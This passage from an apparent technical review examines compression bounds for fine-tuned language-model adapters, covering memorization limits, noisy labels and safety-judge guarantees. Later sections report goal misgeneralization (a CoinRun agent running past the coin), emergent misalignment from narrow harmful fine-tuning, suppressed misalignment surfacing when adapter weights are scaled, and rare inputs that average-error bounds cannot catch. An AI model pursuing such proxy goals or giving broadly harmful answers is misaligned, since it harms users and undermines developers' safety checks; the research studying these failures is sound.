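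These results did not hold in new measurements. In three further tests, each with a gradient statistic chosen in advance, the correlations were −0.10 on Llama-3.1-8B, −0.40 on Qwen3-8B and 0.10 on Qwen2.5-7B with new datasets. With only four or five datasets per test, these figures are rough. The original statistic, which David and colleagues had not chosen in advance, reached 0.70 in the Qwen2.5-7B test. The size of the gain and the base model's loss on the data predicted the rate poorly even on Mistral-7B.

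After training, a simpler rule works well. Multiply the whole update by a number α between 0 and 1, and let α₉₀ be the smallest value that keeps 90 percent of the gain. Rounding to one bit also shrinks the update, by a factor γ. Keeping a fraction p of the rank directions at one bit each takes about p bits per value and has roughly the effect of multiplying the update by pγ. Setting pγ equal to α₉₀ gives

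R*(0.90) ≈ α₉₀/γ

If 30 percent of the update is enough and γ is 0.6, the rate should be about 0.5 bits per value. The rule's typical error was 0.068 bits per value on 42 adapters for five base models that were not used to set the rule. David and colleagues had already measured those rates when they formulated the rule, so the rule still needs a test on new adapters.

The rule suggests that a low behavioral rate may partly reflect an unnecessarily large update. This could explain why training for 16 times as many steps on the same examples lowered the rate.

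David and colleagues also tested the behavioral rate on data with a known information content. They taught a model 128 arbitrary associations, each with one of 16 labels, and varied how many labels they drew independently. Each independent draw contains 4 bits, so the total ranged from 4 to 512 bits. The rate did not follow this total in any simple way, but a code based on the course of training ranked the amounts correctly and gave estimates of 1.1 to 3.5 times the true values.

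### Coding the training run instead of the weights

The code that did better was a form of prequential coding, in which the sender encodes each batch of training data using the current model's probabilities, and then both sender and receiver train their copies of the model on that batch. A batch to which the model gives probability P takes log₂(1/P) bits. The receiver obtains the trained model without receiving any weights, but the message also includes randomness in the data that no model can learn, such as fair coin flips, which take one bit each however long training continues.

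Qiu and colleagues avoid most of this waste with requential coding, the method behind their pretraining guarantees. It works as follows:

1. The sender and receiver start with identical copies of a student model, the same training procedure and the same random seed.
2. The seed lets both generate the same numbered list of candidate batches, drawn from the student's own probabilities P.
3. The sender also has a teacher model, which learns from real data. Using the teacher's probabilities Q, the sender accepts one candidate by a rule that makes the accepted batch a random draw from Q.
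4. The sender transmits the number of the accepted candidate.
5. Both train the student on that batch and repeat the process with the updated student.

Suppose there are only two possible batches, A and B. The student gives each a probability of ½, while the teacher gives ¾ to A and ¼ to B. The sender can go down the list, accepting every A and a random third of the Bs. The accepted batch is then A three quarters of the time, which matches the teacher.

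With a more efficient acceptance rule, the average message takes at most

KL(Q‖P) + 2 log₂(1 + KL(Q‖P)) + 5.21 bits

with the divergence measured in bits. In the example, the divergence is 0.19 bits, whereas specifying a particular batch with the student's probabilities takes 1 bit. The other terms outweigh this saving here, but they become negligible for batches of about a million tokens. Once the student matches the teacher, each message takes only a few bits, however unpredictable the text is.

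For models with 100 million weights trained on 2 billion tokens, requential coding took roughly 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than prequential coding. The prequential code was longer than a file storing every weight at 32 bits, while the requential code took less than 4 bits per weight.

The choice of code can determine whether a larger model has a longer or shorter description. Under a code with a fixed number of bits per weight, larger models always have longer descriptions. Qiu and colleagues found that the requential code needed to reach a given loss became shorter as the number of weights grew a hundredfold. They note that part of this advantage may come from the extra computation a receiver does when running a larger student. Even so, a large weight file is weak evidence that a model is complex.

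Requential codes also give only upper limits. Qiu and colleagues shortened theirs by averaging the teacher over recent training steps and periodically restarting it from the student, and better teachers might shorten it further. The code can only grow during training, so it still includes anything the student learned early and later forgot. It describes the student, not the teacher, so an existing model can be compressed only by training a student to imitate it and encoding that student. Writing out the message is impractical because the number of candidates to search grows exponentially with the divergence between teacher and student.

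Their experiments trained models from scratch. In fine-tuning, the student could start as the base model, but each training step would need a message of at least one bit, so 200 steps would take at least 200 bits. For the smallest adapters, storing the trained parameters takes fewer bits.

### Counting features instead of bits

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, use a different unit. They start with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. If P of the m features in the dictionary are ever active on a sample of text, their measure of complexity is

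P ln(em/P)

where e is the base of natural logarithms. This is an upper limit on the number of nats needed to specify which P features are active. For the smallest GPT-2, 24,399 of 24,576 features were active, and the formula gives about 24,600 nats. Listing the 177 inactive features instead would take about 1,050.

The measure also hardly distinguishes language from noise. In a related experiment, English text activated 24,390 features and random tokens activated 22,901. The resulting guarantees are non-vacuous, but the language model and the autoencoder are both fixed before the evaluation, so Hoeffding's inequality alone would give a tighter bound on the model's loss, as Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge. Their count covers the features a finished model uses on a sample of text, so it can't be converted into the length of a fine-tuning update.

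### Which lengths can be compared

A comparison between two tasks is meaningful when the same decoder, containing the same base model, reads both files and both must meet the same standard of performance. Zhu and colleagues' adapters for programming and database queries nearly meet these conditions. They share a base model, a subspace and a code, but the students keep different shares of their teachers' accuracy, so the standard varies somewhat. Changing only the base model can also show how much it contributes.

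Even then, a file's length is only an upper limit on the number of bits its task needs. The programming file is less than half as long as the one for database queries, but a better code could reverse the order. Showing that one task needs more bits than another requires a lower limit for the first that exceeds an upper limit for the second. Lower limits are easiest to get for random content. If someone draws 512 random bits after fixing the decoder, the chance that those bits have a code shorter than 502 bits is less than one in a thousand. An adapter from which the receiver can recover all 512 will therefore almost always need about 512 bits.

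## What a short code rules out: stored training data

A short adapter file can't hold much of its training data. This is the strongest conclusion we can draw about an adapter's content from its length alone, and the proof is one line long.

Let S be the training sample and W the coded adapter, with a decoder (including the base model) that someone fixed before drawing the sample. The mutual information I(S; W) is the average number of bits that having W saves in describing S. It satisfies

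I(S; W) = H(W) − H(W | S) ≤ H(W) ≤ average length of W

where H(W) is the entropy of the file and H(W | S) is the entropy that remains once the sample is known. The first inequality holds because entropy is never negative. The second is Shannon's source coding theorem, by which no prefix code can have an average length below the entropy. If the file has at most C bits, including its end marker, it carries at most C bits about the sample on average. The proof doesn't depend on the training method, so it covers supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation alike.

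This limit applies to all the examples combined. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the examples are independent, the bits stored about each one add up to no more than the entropy of the trained model.

### An 80-bit file and 792 coin flips

The 80-bit safety-judge adapter of Lamb and colleagues could not have memorized 792 random labels. Suppose someone labels 792 prompts "safe" or "unsafe" by flipping a fair coin. With the prompts and the decoder fixed, 80-bit files can produce at most 2^80 of the 2^792 possible lists of labels, so the chance that any such file reproduces the coin-flip labels is at most 1 in 2^712. In general, fitting n random yes-or-no labels perfectly takes about n bits.

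A partial fit takes fewer. If the model gets a share e of the random labels wrong on average, then

n(1 − H₂(e)) ≤ C, where H₂(e) = e log₂(1/e) + (1 − e) log₂(1/(1 − e))

For 792 coin-flip labels and an 80-bit adapter, the error rate e is at least 31.5 percent. An adapter of this size might get 68 percent of the labels right instead of 50, but only if training found the best of all 2^80 possible files.

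*Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights* (2020) uses Fano's inequality, a similar result for any number of classes, to study data in which only some labels are wrong. With ten classes and 80 percent of the labels wrong at random, a classifier whose weights hold no information about the wrong labels makes training errors at least 80 percent of the time. With one bit of such information per example, the minimum error rate falls to 40.5 percent.

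### What the limit leaves open

Real labels are partly predictable, and labels the base model already gets right take almost no space to store. If the base model got 784 of the 792 labels right, the adapter would only need to record which eight to change, which takes about 62 bits. An 80-bit adapter could therefore, in principle, have memorized every mistake. If the base model got 22 percent wrong, as the larger Llama Guard may have on the Egida data, recording the mistakes would take about 600 bits. An 80-bit adapter that corrected most of those mistakes would have to use some pattern in them.

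The limit also applies to the total, not to each person's data. Eighty bits is an average of a tenth of a bit per example, but it is also enough to store three arbitrary eight-digit numbers. If the base model can encode ordinary email at 3 bits per token, the email company's 2,400-bit file could hold one 800-token message word for word.

Facts that the base model already stores don't count toward the theorem's limit. Suppose a private record was in the pretraining data, but the base model rarely repeats it. An adapter of a few bits might make the model repeat the record readily, even though the adapter file would contain almost nothing about it. The theorem limits what the file adds for someone who could already extract everything from the base model.

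### Random labels in ordinary networks

Ordinary networks have more than enough capacity to memorize random labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained an Inception network on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with labels chosen at random from its ten classes. The network reached 100 percent accuracy on the training images but 9.8 percent on new ones, about what guessing would give. Trained on the true labels with the same settings, it reached 86 percent on new images. A random choice among ten classes contains 3.3 bits, so the network trained on random labels must have held about 166,000 bits about them, only a tenth of a bit for each of its 1.6 million weights. On ImageNet, a network fitted 95.2 percent of a million random labels from 1,000 categories, which takes about 9 million bits.

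These results undermined explanations of generalization based on what an architecture can fit. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that if the available networks formed a simple class, training on random labels would leave many training errors, but it leaves almost none. Compression bounds avoid this problem because code length is a property of the trained network. The same architecture can yield a network with a short code when the labels follow a pattern, but not when it has fitted random labels.

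### Memorization measured in bits

The theorem gives an upper limit, but a file may store much less than its length allows. To measure how much models actually store, Morris and colleagues trained small GPT-style models from scratch on random token sequences. As the dataset grew, the number of stored bits rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so nearly all the added length went unused. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed a similar procedure with other transformers but found only about 0.8 bits per weight.

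On real text, a model can also predict a passage well because it has learned the language. Morris and colleagues therefore counted as memorization only the bits a model saved beyond what a stronger reference model would save. Memorization fell as the training set grew. With enough text and no duplicates, the models completed passages from their training data about as often as passages they had never seen.

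Tan and colleagues made the same measurement for adapters. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, or 704 bits in total. On a frozen model with 2.2 million weights, LoRA adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained number, while full fine-tuning stored 3.95. Rank-1 adapters on two Qwen2.5 models reached 2.0 to 2.5 bits, and these figures were still rising when training ended. At 2 bits per number, a rank-16 adapter for a model with 7 billion weights could hold about 10 megabytes of random data, a million times as much as an 80-bit file.

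Pretraining can shorten the description of a language skill, but it doesn't help a model store random data. Qwen2.5-0.5B initially needs 1,068 bits to encode a 704-bit random sequence, because it assigns higher probability to tokens that resemble language. An adapter has to correct these probabilities before it can save any of the 704 bits. In Tan and colleagues' small models, a frozen network with random weights supported slightly more storage than a pretrained one, once training could adjust the overall scale of its outputs.

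Ordinary fine-tuning can leave most of this capacity unused, so a long file can contain very little training data. Tan and colleagues trained the same kind of adapter to add three-digit numbers, using either supervised fine-tuning or the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO. Both methods reached about 94 to 96 percent accuracy. The researchers measured how much better each adapter predicted its 2,000 training answers than unseen ones, then subtracted the difference they found for adapters trained on other sums. Supervised fine-tuning had stored about 193 bits specific to its examples and GRPO about 57, in an adapter with 2.2 million trained numbers.

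A second task had random codes hidden among its training answers. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92 percent of the information in two-digit codes and 60 percent in eight-digit ones. GRPO stored none, since a model can't earn a reward for a code it almost never produces. This agrees with the argument that a right-or-wrong reward supplies at most one bit. Under that limit, GRPO could still store answers the model often gives, which probably explains the 57 bits in the addition task. The experiment used one small model and artificial tasks, so the ratio between the two methods may differ for other models and tasks.

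### Learnable structure and random content

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a general way to separate what a learner can use from what it could only memorize. They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimizes

|P| + E[ log₂ 1/P(X) ]

The first term is the program's length in bits, and the second is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using the program's probabilities. When their sum is at its minimum, the first term is the data's epiplexity, or learnable structure, and the second is its time-bounded entropy, or random content.

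The email sorter gives a rough illustration. Its file has 2,400 bits, and its predictions are wrong 3 percent of the time. Encoding the 40,000 labels given those predictions takes about 7,800 more bits, for a total of about 10,200, far below the 40,000 bits of a plain list. Suppose the company lengthened the file to store the sorter's errors as exceptions. If the errors follow no pattern, this would add about as many bits to the first term as it removed from the second. The definition breaks ties in favor of the shorter program, so patternless exceptions stay in the second term. A file of randomly generated passwords likewise has high entropy and almost no epiplexity.

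The division between structure and random content depends on the learner's computing power. A pseudorandom generator turns a short seed into a long string, so someone with unlimited time could describe the string by its seed. Finzi and colleagues prove that the string is almost entirely random content to any learner restricted to polynomial time. The order of the data matters too. When they trained models on chess games, putting the final position before the moves raised both the epiplexity and the entropy, because working out the moves from the position is harder than working out the position from the moves.

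An adapter's code length therefore doesn't measure the content of the data. It leaves out information already in the base model and anything the adapter failed to learn. It may also include stored examples, since ordinary training doesn't minimize the two-part sum. An inefficient code adds further bits that correspond to neither structure nor noise. Even the ranking of datasets can change with the quantity measured. Qiu and colleagues found far more learnable structure in text than in image data, although the images had higher entropy. Finzi and colleagues' definition can take a pretrained model as given, as fine-tuning would require, but they leave that case for later work.

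### Compressing an adapter trained on wrong explanations

If skills have short descriptions and noise has long ones, compressing an adapter might remove the noise and keep the skill. An experiment by David and colleagues seems to show this. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 32,000 math problems, giving each problem its own correct final answer but the explanation from a different problem. Accuracy on the GSM8K math problems fell from 77.6 percent for the base model to 23.7 percent. It rose to 82.9 percent after they removed half of the adapter's rank directions and rounded the rest to one bit per number. An adapter trained on the right explanations scored 83.2 percent.

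Of the 59 points regained, 54 only bring the model back to where it started, which deleting the adapter would also have done. The remaining 5 points show that the damaged adapter contained something useful.

Shrinking the update can produce both effects. If α is the fraction of the update that one applies, the change in accuracy near the base model is roughly

aα − bα²/2

where a is the initial rate of improvement and b measures how quickly further movement becomes harmful. With a = 46 and b = 200, in percentage points, the full update loses 54 points, while 23 percent of it gains 5.3. Any fraction below 46 percent beats the base model. Coarse rounding and dropping directions both shrink an update, so they can improve accuracy without distinguishing noise from skill.

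David and colleagues tested this explanation by treating the same damaged adapters in several ways:

| Treatment | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 23.8% |
| Whole update scaled down to the size of its strongest direction | 23.9% |
| Strongest direction only, 16 bits per number | 42.8% |
| All directions, 1 bit per number | 65.1% |
| Projection onto one random direction, 16 bits per number | 80.1% |
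| Strongest direction only, 1 bit per number | 83.2% |

Keeping only the strongest direction at full precision and scaling it down recovered most of what one-bit rounding had achieved. Rounding did slightly better than scaling to the same size. The random projection recovered almost as much without any information about which directions were harmful. But scaling the whole update to the size of its strongest direction did nothing, so the choice of directions matters. In a separate analysis, the strongest directions did the most harm and some of the middle ones helped.

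The information limit can't explain the recovery, because the compressed files are still large. The smallest is 0.4 megabytes, or 3.2 million bits. Recording which explanation went with which problem, if the pairing was random, would take about 430,000 bits, less than a seventh of that file. The model also saw each example only once, so it probably didn't memorize the pairings. More likely, it learned a general habit of writing explanations unrelated to the question. That habit may take fewer bits to describe than the skill of solving the problem, in which case a preference for short codes would favor the habit.

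Recovery was also weakest where fine-tuning had the most to teach. These Qwen2.5 results use the strongest direction at one bit per number:

| Model size (weights) | Base model | Damaged | Compressed | Right explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.0% | 9.4% | 25.0% | 45.2% |
| 1.5 billion | 51.6% | 13.6% | 59.0% | 67.6% |
| 3 billion | 60.4% | 17.4% | 71.0% | 74.0% |
| 7 billion | 75.6% | 22.8% | 80.8% | 81.0% |

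The right explanations improved the smallest model by 22 points, and compressing its damaged adapter recovered only 2 of those points. For the largest model, compression recovered almost all of the gain, which was only 5 points. Compression can also make an undamaged adapter worse. Rounding every direction to one bit raised the damaged Mistral-7B adapter's score from 15.7 to 24.2 percent but lowered the undamaged adapter's score from 68.9 to 59.3 percent.

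David and colleagues also report that on harder math tests, the compressed adapter kept 97 percent of the base model's accuracy, while the adapter trained on the right explanations kept 44 percent. Part of this difference probably comes from the answer format. On a four-choice test of high-school mathematics, the second adapter scored 1 percent. Guessing would score about 25 percent, so it must usually have failed to name a choice. The gap was much smaller on MATH-500, where the model writes out its answer. There the compressed adapter scored 59.0 percent and the second adapter 49.5.

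The experiment shows that one adapter can contain both useful and harmful changes, and that shrinking it can keep more of the useful changes than of the harmful ones. It doesn't show that the removed bits encoded noise or that the remaining bits encoded skill. David and colleagues corrupted their data deliberately, and they leave open whether mistakes in ordinary fine-tuning data behave the same way.

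## Why a short code does not identify the learned objective

A file too short to store its training examples has to rely on patterns in them. But several patterns often lead to the same answers, and a compression bound doesn't show which one a model has learned. For a given sample and confidence level, the bound depends only on the model's training error and code length. The proof doesn't involve the training reward, so Zhu and colleagues could state their main guarantee for plain accuracy even though their text-to-SQL training used a three-level reward that also punished malformed queries.

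### Two rules with the same error

Suppose every complaint among the company's 40,000 emails came through a website form that adds a case number at the bottom of the message. Two adapters could then produce the same labels, one by detecting dissatisfaction in what customers write and the other by detecting the case number. If staff mislabeled 3 percent of the emails by accident, both adapters have a training error of 3 percent. They also agree on every new email from the same source.

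Suppose the adapter that reads the message takes 2,400 bits and the one that looks for a case number takes 300. The finite-hypothesis bound then limits their error rates to 17.5 and 8.3 percent, respectively. The two sorters have the same expected error despite these different limits, because they always agree. If the company knew that they always agree, it could use the 8.3 percent limit for both.

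Now suppose the company starts adding a case number to every email it receives. The first adapter works as before, but the second, which has the better guarantee, labels every email a complaint. Its guarantee was correct but covered only emails from the old source.

The intended rule could also have the shorter code. If the base model already recognizes complaints but has not learned to use case numbers, an adapter that relies on the message could take fewer bits to encode than one that relies on the case number.

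### The agent that ran past the coin

The video game agent from the introduction is a real case of two objectives that coincide in training. In the game, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* trained the agent with a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. The coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "run to the right end" earned the same reward on every training level.

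A program generated the levels, and the agent learned to complete new ones. A compression bound certifies this kind of generalization. When the researchers put the coin in a random place, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

This failure may not be visible from the score alone. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a standard agent that got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels with random coin positions, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. Agents often hit a coin by chance because it is in their path, and the 3.63-point difference could come from the standard agent being better at avoiding hazards.

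More varied training data reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins placed throughout the rightmost 20 percent of the level could find coins anywhere in the level.

The two objectives can differ very little in expected reward. Random levels make up 2 percent of all levels. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it by accident in about 55 percent of them, it misses the coin in the other 45 percent, or about 0.9 percent of all levels. Most of the guarantees for fine-tuned models in earlier sections had complexity penalties of several percentage points, so they could not have detected a difference this small.

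In a maze experiment from the same research, researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. "Go to the yellow thing" and "go to the line" are about equally short in English, so no one could have predicted the agent's preference for color over shape from the length of the description.

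### Inputs that are rare in training

An error bound limits an average over all inputs, so the errors can be concentrated in any group of inputs that is rare enough. Let A be a group with probability p, and let R_A(h) be the error rate within it. Errors in A are only part of all errors, so

R(h) ≥ p · R_A(h), and therefore R_A(h) ≤ R(h)/p

The tightest guarantee for a safety judge on BeaverTails limits its error rate over all inputs to about 17 percent. This implies an error rate of at most 34 percent for a group that makes up half of all inputs, and at most 51 percent for a group that makes up a third. For a group that makes up less than 17 percent, the guarantee implies no limit. If questions about weapons were that rare, for example, the judge could be wrong about all of them and still satisfy the guarantee.

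The developer can do better by naming groups before seeing the data and computing a separate bound for each. Each bound has the same code length but fewer examples, so the penalty is larger. With 300,000 examples and an 80-bit adapter, the Hoeffding penalty is 10 points for a group with 1 percent of the examples and 33 points for a group with 0.1 percent. For a group with 0.01 percent, or 30 examples, the bound is vacuous. Requiring the bounds to hold for a hundred groups at once increases these penalties only slightly.

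This works only for groups that someone thought to name and that appear in the sample. Suppose a model behaves as intended except on one kind of input, which occurs once in a million messages. A sample of 300,000 messages has a 74 percent chance of containing no such input. The unintended behavior raises the expected error by at most one in a million, which is far too little for any of these bounds to detect. Yet a service that handles ten million messages a day would receive about ten such inputs daily.

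### A new distribution needs new labels

When the distribution of inputs changes, the error rate can rise by as much as the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of inputs. This distance is close to 1 when coins move from the end of the level to random positions, because almost no new level looks like a training level. A guarantee on the error rate for the old levels then puts almost no limit on the error rate for the new ones.

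Zhu and colleagues prove a bound for this situation that requires labeled data from the new distribution. Let Q be the new distribution, and suppose the developer draws m′ prompts from it and samples n′ answers to each. With probability at least 1 − δ, a model h chosen without using these prompts satisfies

R_Q(h) ≥ R̂_Q(h) − Δ(1 + 1/√n′) √( log(2/δ) / 2m′ )

where R_Q(h) is the expected reward under Q and R̂_Q(h) is the average reward on the new sample.

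Like any test-set bound, this one has no code-length term, because the developer fixed the model before drawing the new prompts. Compression therefore can't tighten it, and can weaken the guarantee if rounding lowers the score. Code length would matter again only if the developer trained on the new prompts, which would make Q the training distribution.

Zhu and colleagues applied this bound to their four students, testing each on the three domains it had not been trained for. With 4,096 prompts and 64 answers to each, the penalty is 2.4 percentage points. All 12 guarantees were non-vacuous, and nine were higher than the untrained base model's accuracy. A non-vacuous guarantee can still be low, and one of those for text-to-SQL was only 4.7 percent.

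Transfer between domains depended strongly on the direction. The student trained on mathematics improved on the base model in all three other domains, and its guaranteed accuracy on general knowledge was 25.9 points above the base model's accuracy. The text-to-SQL student's guaranteed accuracy on mathematics was 4.0 points below the base model's accuracy, though the penalty accounts for more than half of that shortfall.

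These two students' files are nearly the same length, at 7,726 bits for mathematics and 7,987 for text-to-SQL. The programming and general-knowledge files are less than half as long, but neither of those students transferred as well as the mathematics student. Four adapters are too few to establish a pattern, but among these four, a shorter file did not mean better performance in other domains.

### When length could still be evidence

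The bound can't distinguish between objectives that agree in training, but code length might still help predict which one training will produce. Suppose that, among adapters that fit the data equally well, training returns each one with a probability proportional to 2^(−code length). If two objectives have one such adapter each, and one adapter's code is 10 bits shorter, training is about 1,000 times as likely to return that adapter.

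Most objectives have many adapters that implement them, and each one adds to the objective's total weight. Each extra bit halves a file's weight, so 1,024 different 90-bit files together have as much weight as one 80-bit file. The shortest file can therefore indicate the wrong objective if another objective has many files that are only slightly longer.

Several experiments bear on whether training has a preference of this kind. None measures the code lengths of two competing objectives directly.

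### Narrow and general solutions to the same data

Fine-tuning a model on harmful examples from one narrow area, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a research update on the forum LessWrong, compares two ways for a model to fit 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The general solution is to give harmful answers on any subject, and the narrow one is to give them only to medical questions. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave bad advice on about 60 percent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 percent of general questions.

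The narrow solution was hard to produce. When the researchers mixed in good advice on other subjects, the model still became generally misaligned even when only one example in six was bad. When they diluted the bad advice 1 to 12, general misalignment disappeared, but so did nearly all the bad medical advice. They finally produced the narrow solution by penalizing changes to the model's predictions on non-medical questions. That model gave bad advice on up to 65 percent of medical questions but no misaligned answers to the general test questions.

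The researchers then compared the two solutions using three kinds of single-layer adapter: a rank-1 LoRA, a rank-32 LoRA, and a steering vector, which is a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activity. In each case, the general solution reached a lower training loss with a smaller change to the weights. Its loss also rose more slowly when they added noise to the adapter. When they removed the penalty and kept training the narrow solution, it turned into the general one.

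The experiment measures the size of the change and its tolerance for noise, not bits, but the two are related. Suppose the code uses a bell-shaped prior with standard deviation σ for each trained number. Storing the value w, rounded to steps of size s, then takes about

w²/(2σ² ln 2) + log₂( σ√(2π)/s ) bits

Smaller numbers take fewer bits to encode, and an adapter that still works when its numbers are rounded in steps twice as large saves one bit per number. The general solution therefore probably has the shorter code, although nobody has encoded both solutions and compared them.

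The experiment doesn't isolate a preference for simplicity, because the general solution also fitted the training data better and training would have favored it for that reason alone. One commenter on the post suggests that it fitted better because, unlike a model that gives bad advice only on medical questions, it doesn't have to decide whether each question is medical. The narrower model must hedge when it is unsure. If it were 95 percent sure each time, hedging would add about 0.07 bits of loss per example, or roughly 440 bits over 6,000 examples.

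When the penalty was too weak, some models gave no misaligned answers to the general questions with the adapter at normal strength, but did when the researchers scaled up its weights. The adapter had learned the general solution in a suppressed form.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, question whether there is one general solution. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code and on bad medical, financial and sports advice, the last three from the 2025 study *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. They scored the answers to 822 chat prompts for harmfulness and measured each prompt's distance from the training data in the base model's internal activity. Answers to more distant prompts tended to be less harmful, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07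 for models without the harmful fine-tuning.

The direction of the internal change also depended on the training data. In one model, the directions learned from medical and financial advice were similar (0.77, where 1 means identical), while those learned from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made that model more misaligned. Rewriting a dataset from advice into code, or the reverse, cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average. "Be harmful" is therefore too simple a description of what these adapters encode. Anyone reporting a code length for "the general objective" would have to specify which of several changes it describes.

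In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for other solutions by varying the learning rate schedule. They trained a 32-billion-weight model on risky financial advice and found no run with clearly less general misalignment at the same or a lower training loss. The apparent differences between runs shrank as they evaluated more answers. This suggests that training on these data has a strong bias, but the bias could be towards low loss, small changes or ease of learning as much as towards short codes.

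### The volume of networks that generalize badly

If many nearby settings of the weights give almost the same behavior, describing that behavior takes little precision and therefore few bits. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) measure the volume of this region of similar behavior. They move a trained network's weights in random directions until its predictions have changed by a set amount. From the distances moved, they estimate the probability that randomly initialized weights would land in the region. The negative logarithm of this probability works as a description length.

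Scherlis and Belrose compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights each. They trained one normally and "poisoned" the other by adding a term to its training loss that rewarded it for doing badly on a separate set of images. Both fitted the ordinary training data, but the poisoned network did worse on new images. It also had the smaller volume, and so the longer description, even when Scherlis and Belrose measured the volume using only training images on which the two networks behaved alike.

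This is the most encouraging result for the idea that length contains information beyond training error. Two networks looked the same on the ordinary training data, and the one with the hidden defect had the longer description. But the defect added a requirement. The poisoned network had to classify the training images correctly and also get other images wrong, which is harder to specify than classifying images correctly in general. A proxy such as "run to the right" can be simpler than the intended objective, so a network that learned the proxy could have the shorter description.

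The measurements are also very rough. For a language model with 31 million weights, Scherlis and Belrose estimate a probability of one in 10 to the power of 360 million. That is about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 per weight, which is more than the 32 bits needed to store each weight at full precision. Their method almost always underestimates the volume, and they say it is unclear how close the estimates are to the true volume.

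Volume also determines only part of what training produces. For two regions A and B of weight space that both fit the training data, Scherlis and Belrose write

log( Pr(A)/Pr(B) ) = log( volume of A / volume of B ) + log( density in A / density in B )

Pr(A) is the probability that training ends in A. The density is how much more likely training is to end at a typical point of A than random initialization is to start there. If training sampled fairly from all the weights that fit the data, the second term would be zero and volume alone would determine Pr(A). Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks. They find it more plausible that the first term is usually larger than the second, but call for more research to test this.

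Fine-tuning starts from the base model, so the relevant volume is in the space of changes to that model. Their experiments measure volume relative to random initialization, so they don't cover fine-tuning.

### Compressed adapters and other tasks

A short adapter might still leave the base model's behavior mostly unchanged outside the training task. David and colleagues' experiment on wrong explanations offers some support for this. On harder math tests, the compressed adapter kept 97 percent of the base model's accuracy, while the uncompressed one trained on the right explanations kept 44 percent, although the answer format probably accounts for part of the gap. On tests further from math, both adapters mostly stayed within a few points of the base model. Exceptions included a test of everyday reasoning, on which the base model scored 85.5 percent, the compressed adapter 84.5 and the uncompressed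 one 71.0.

David and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish a general link between shorter descriptions and better behavior on unfamiliar inputs, because the two adapters differed in training data as well as length. Scaling the uncompressed adapter down to a matching size did not eliminate the difference in behavior, so the size of the change does not fully explain it. A cleaner test would compress the adapter trained on the right explanations to the same file size and compare it with its original.

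A short file can also change a model's behavior drastically. The smallest safety-judge adapters store one shared scale in 16 bits, whether the scale is tiny or huge. A large enough scale would ruin the judge's answers on every input. The file's length limits how many different changes it could encode, but not how large those changes are.

### From a shorter file to a likelier objective

Even if training favors short descriptions, researchers would find it hard to infer the learned objective from the file lengths they can measure. These lengths are only upper limits on the shortest possible descriptions, so a better code could reverse their order. In the email example, a better code might store the 2,400-bit adapter in 200 bits, fewer than its rival's 300.

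The prior in a bound may also differ from what training favors because, as Lamb and colleagues note, the guarantee assumes nothing about the learning algorithm. A tight bound shows that training found an adapter that the chosen code compresses into a short file, but not that training favored such adapters.

Gradient descent may favor objectives for reasons that have little to do with code length. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests that agents tend to learn proxies that use simpler features or provide feedback more often than the intended objective. Frequent feedback makes an objective easier to learn but not necessarily shorter to describe, so an agent could learn a proxy even if its code is longer than that of the intended objective.

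If training does favor short codes, it may still favor the wrong objective. In the medical-advice experiment, the solution that was easier to reach was also more broadly harmful. Developers could then use a reliable measure of code length to detect when an unintended objective has a shorter code than the intended one, and add training examples that distinguish the two, as the random coins did.

### A measurement that would test the link

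The comparison that's missing is between the shortest codes for two objectives on the same base model at equal training error. An experiment could work as follows:

1. Choose a task in which an intended rule and a proxy give the same answers on all the training data, and prepare a second set of inputs on which they differ.
2. Train one group of adapters on the training data plus separating examples labeled by the intended rule, and another group on the same inputs labeled by the proxy.
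3. Compress the adapters in both groups with the same decoder, trying the same range of subspace sizes and rounding precisions.
4. For each objective, record the shortest file that stays below a set training error and follows its rule on separating inputs held back from training.
5. Train new adapters on the ambiguous data alone, using many random seeds, and count how often they follow each rule.

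Code length correctly predicts the learned objective if the rule with the shorter code wins in step 5. One pair of rules would be weak evidence, so the experiment needs many pairs, some in which the proxy has the shorter code and some in which the intended rule does. If code length were unrelated to the outcome, the rule with the shorter code would win in at least nine of ten pairs only about 1 percent of the time.

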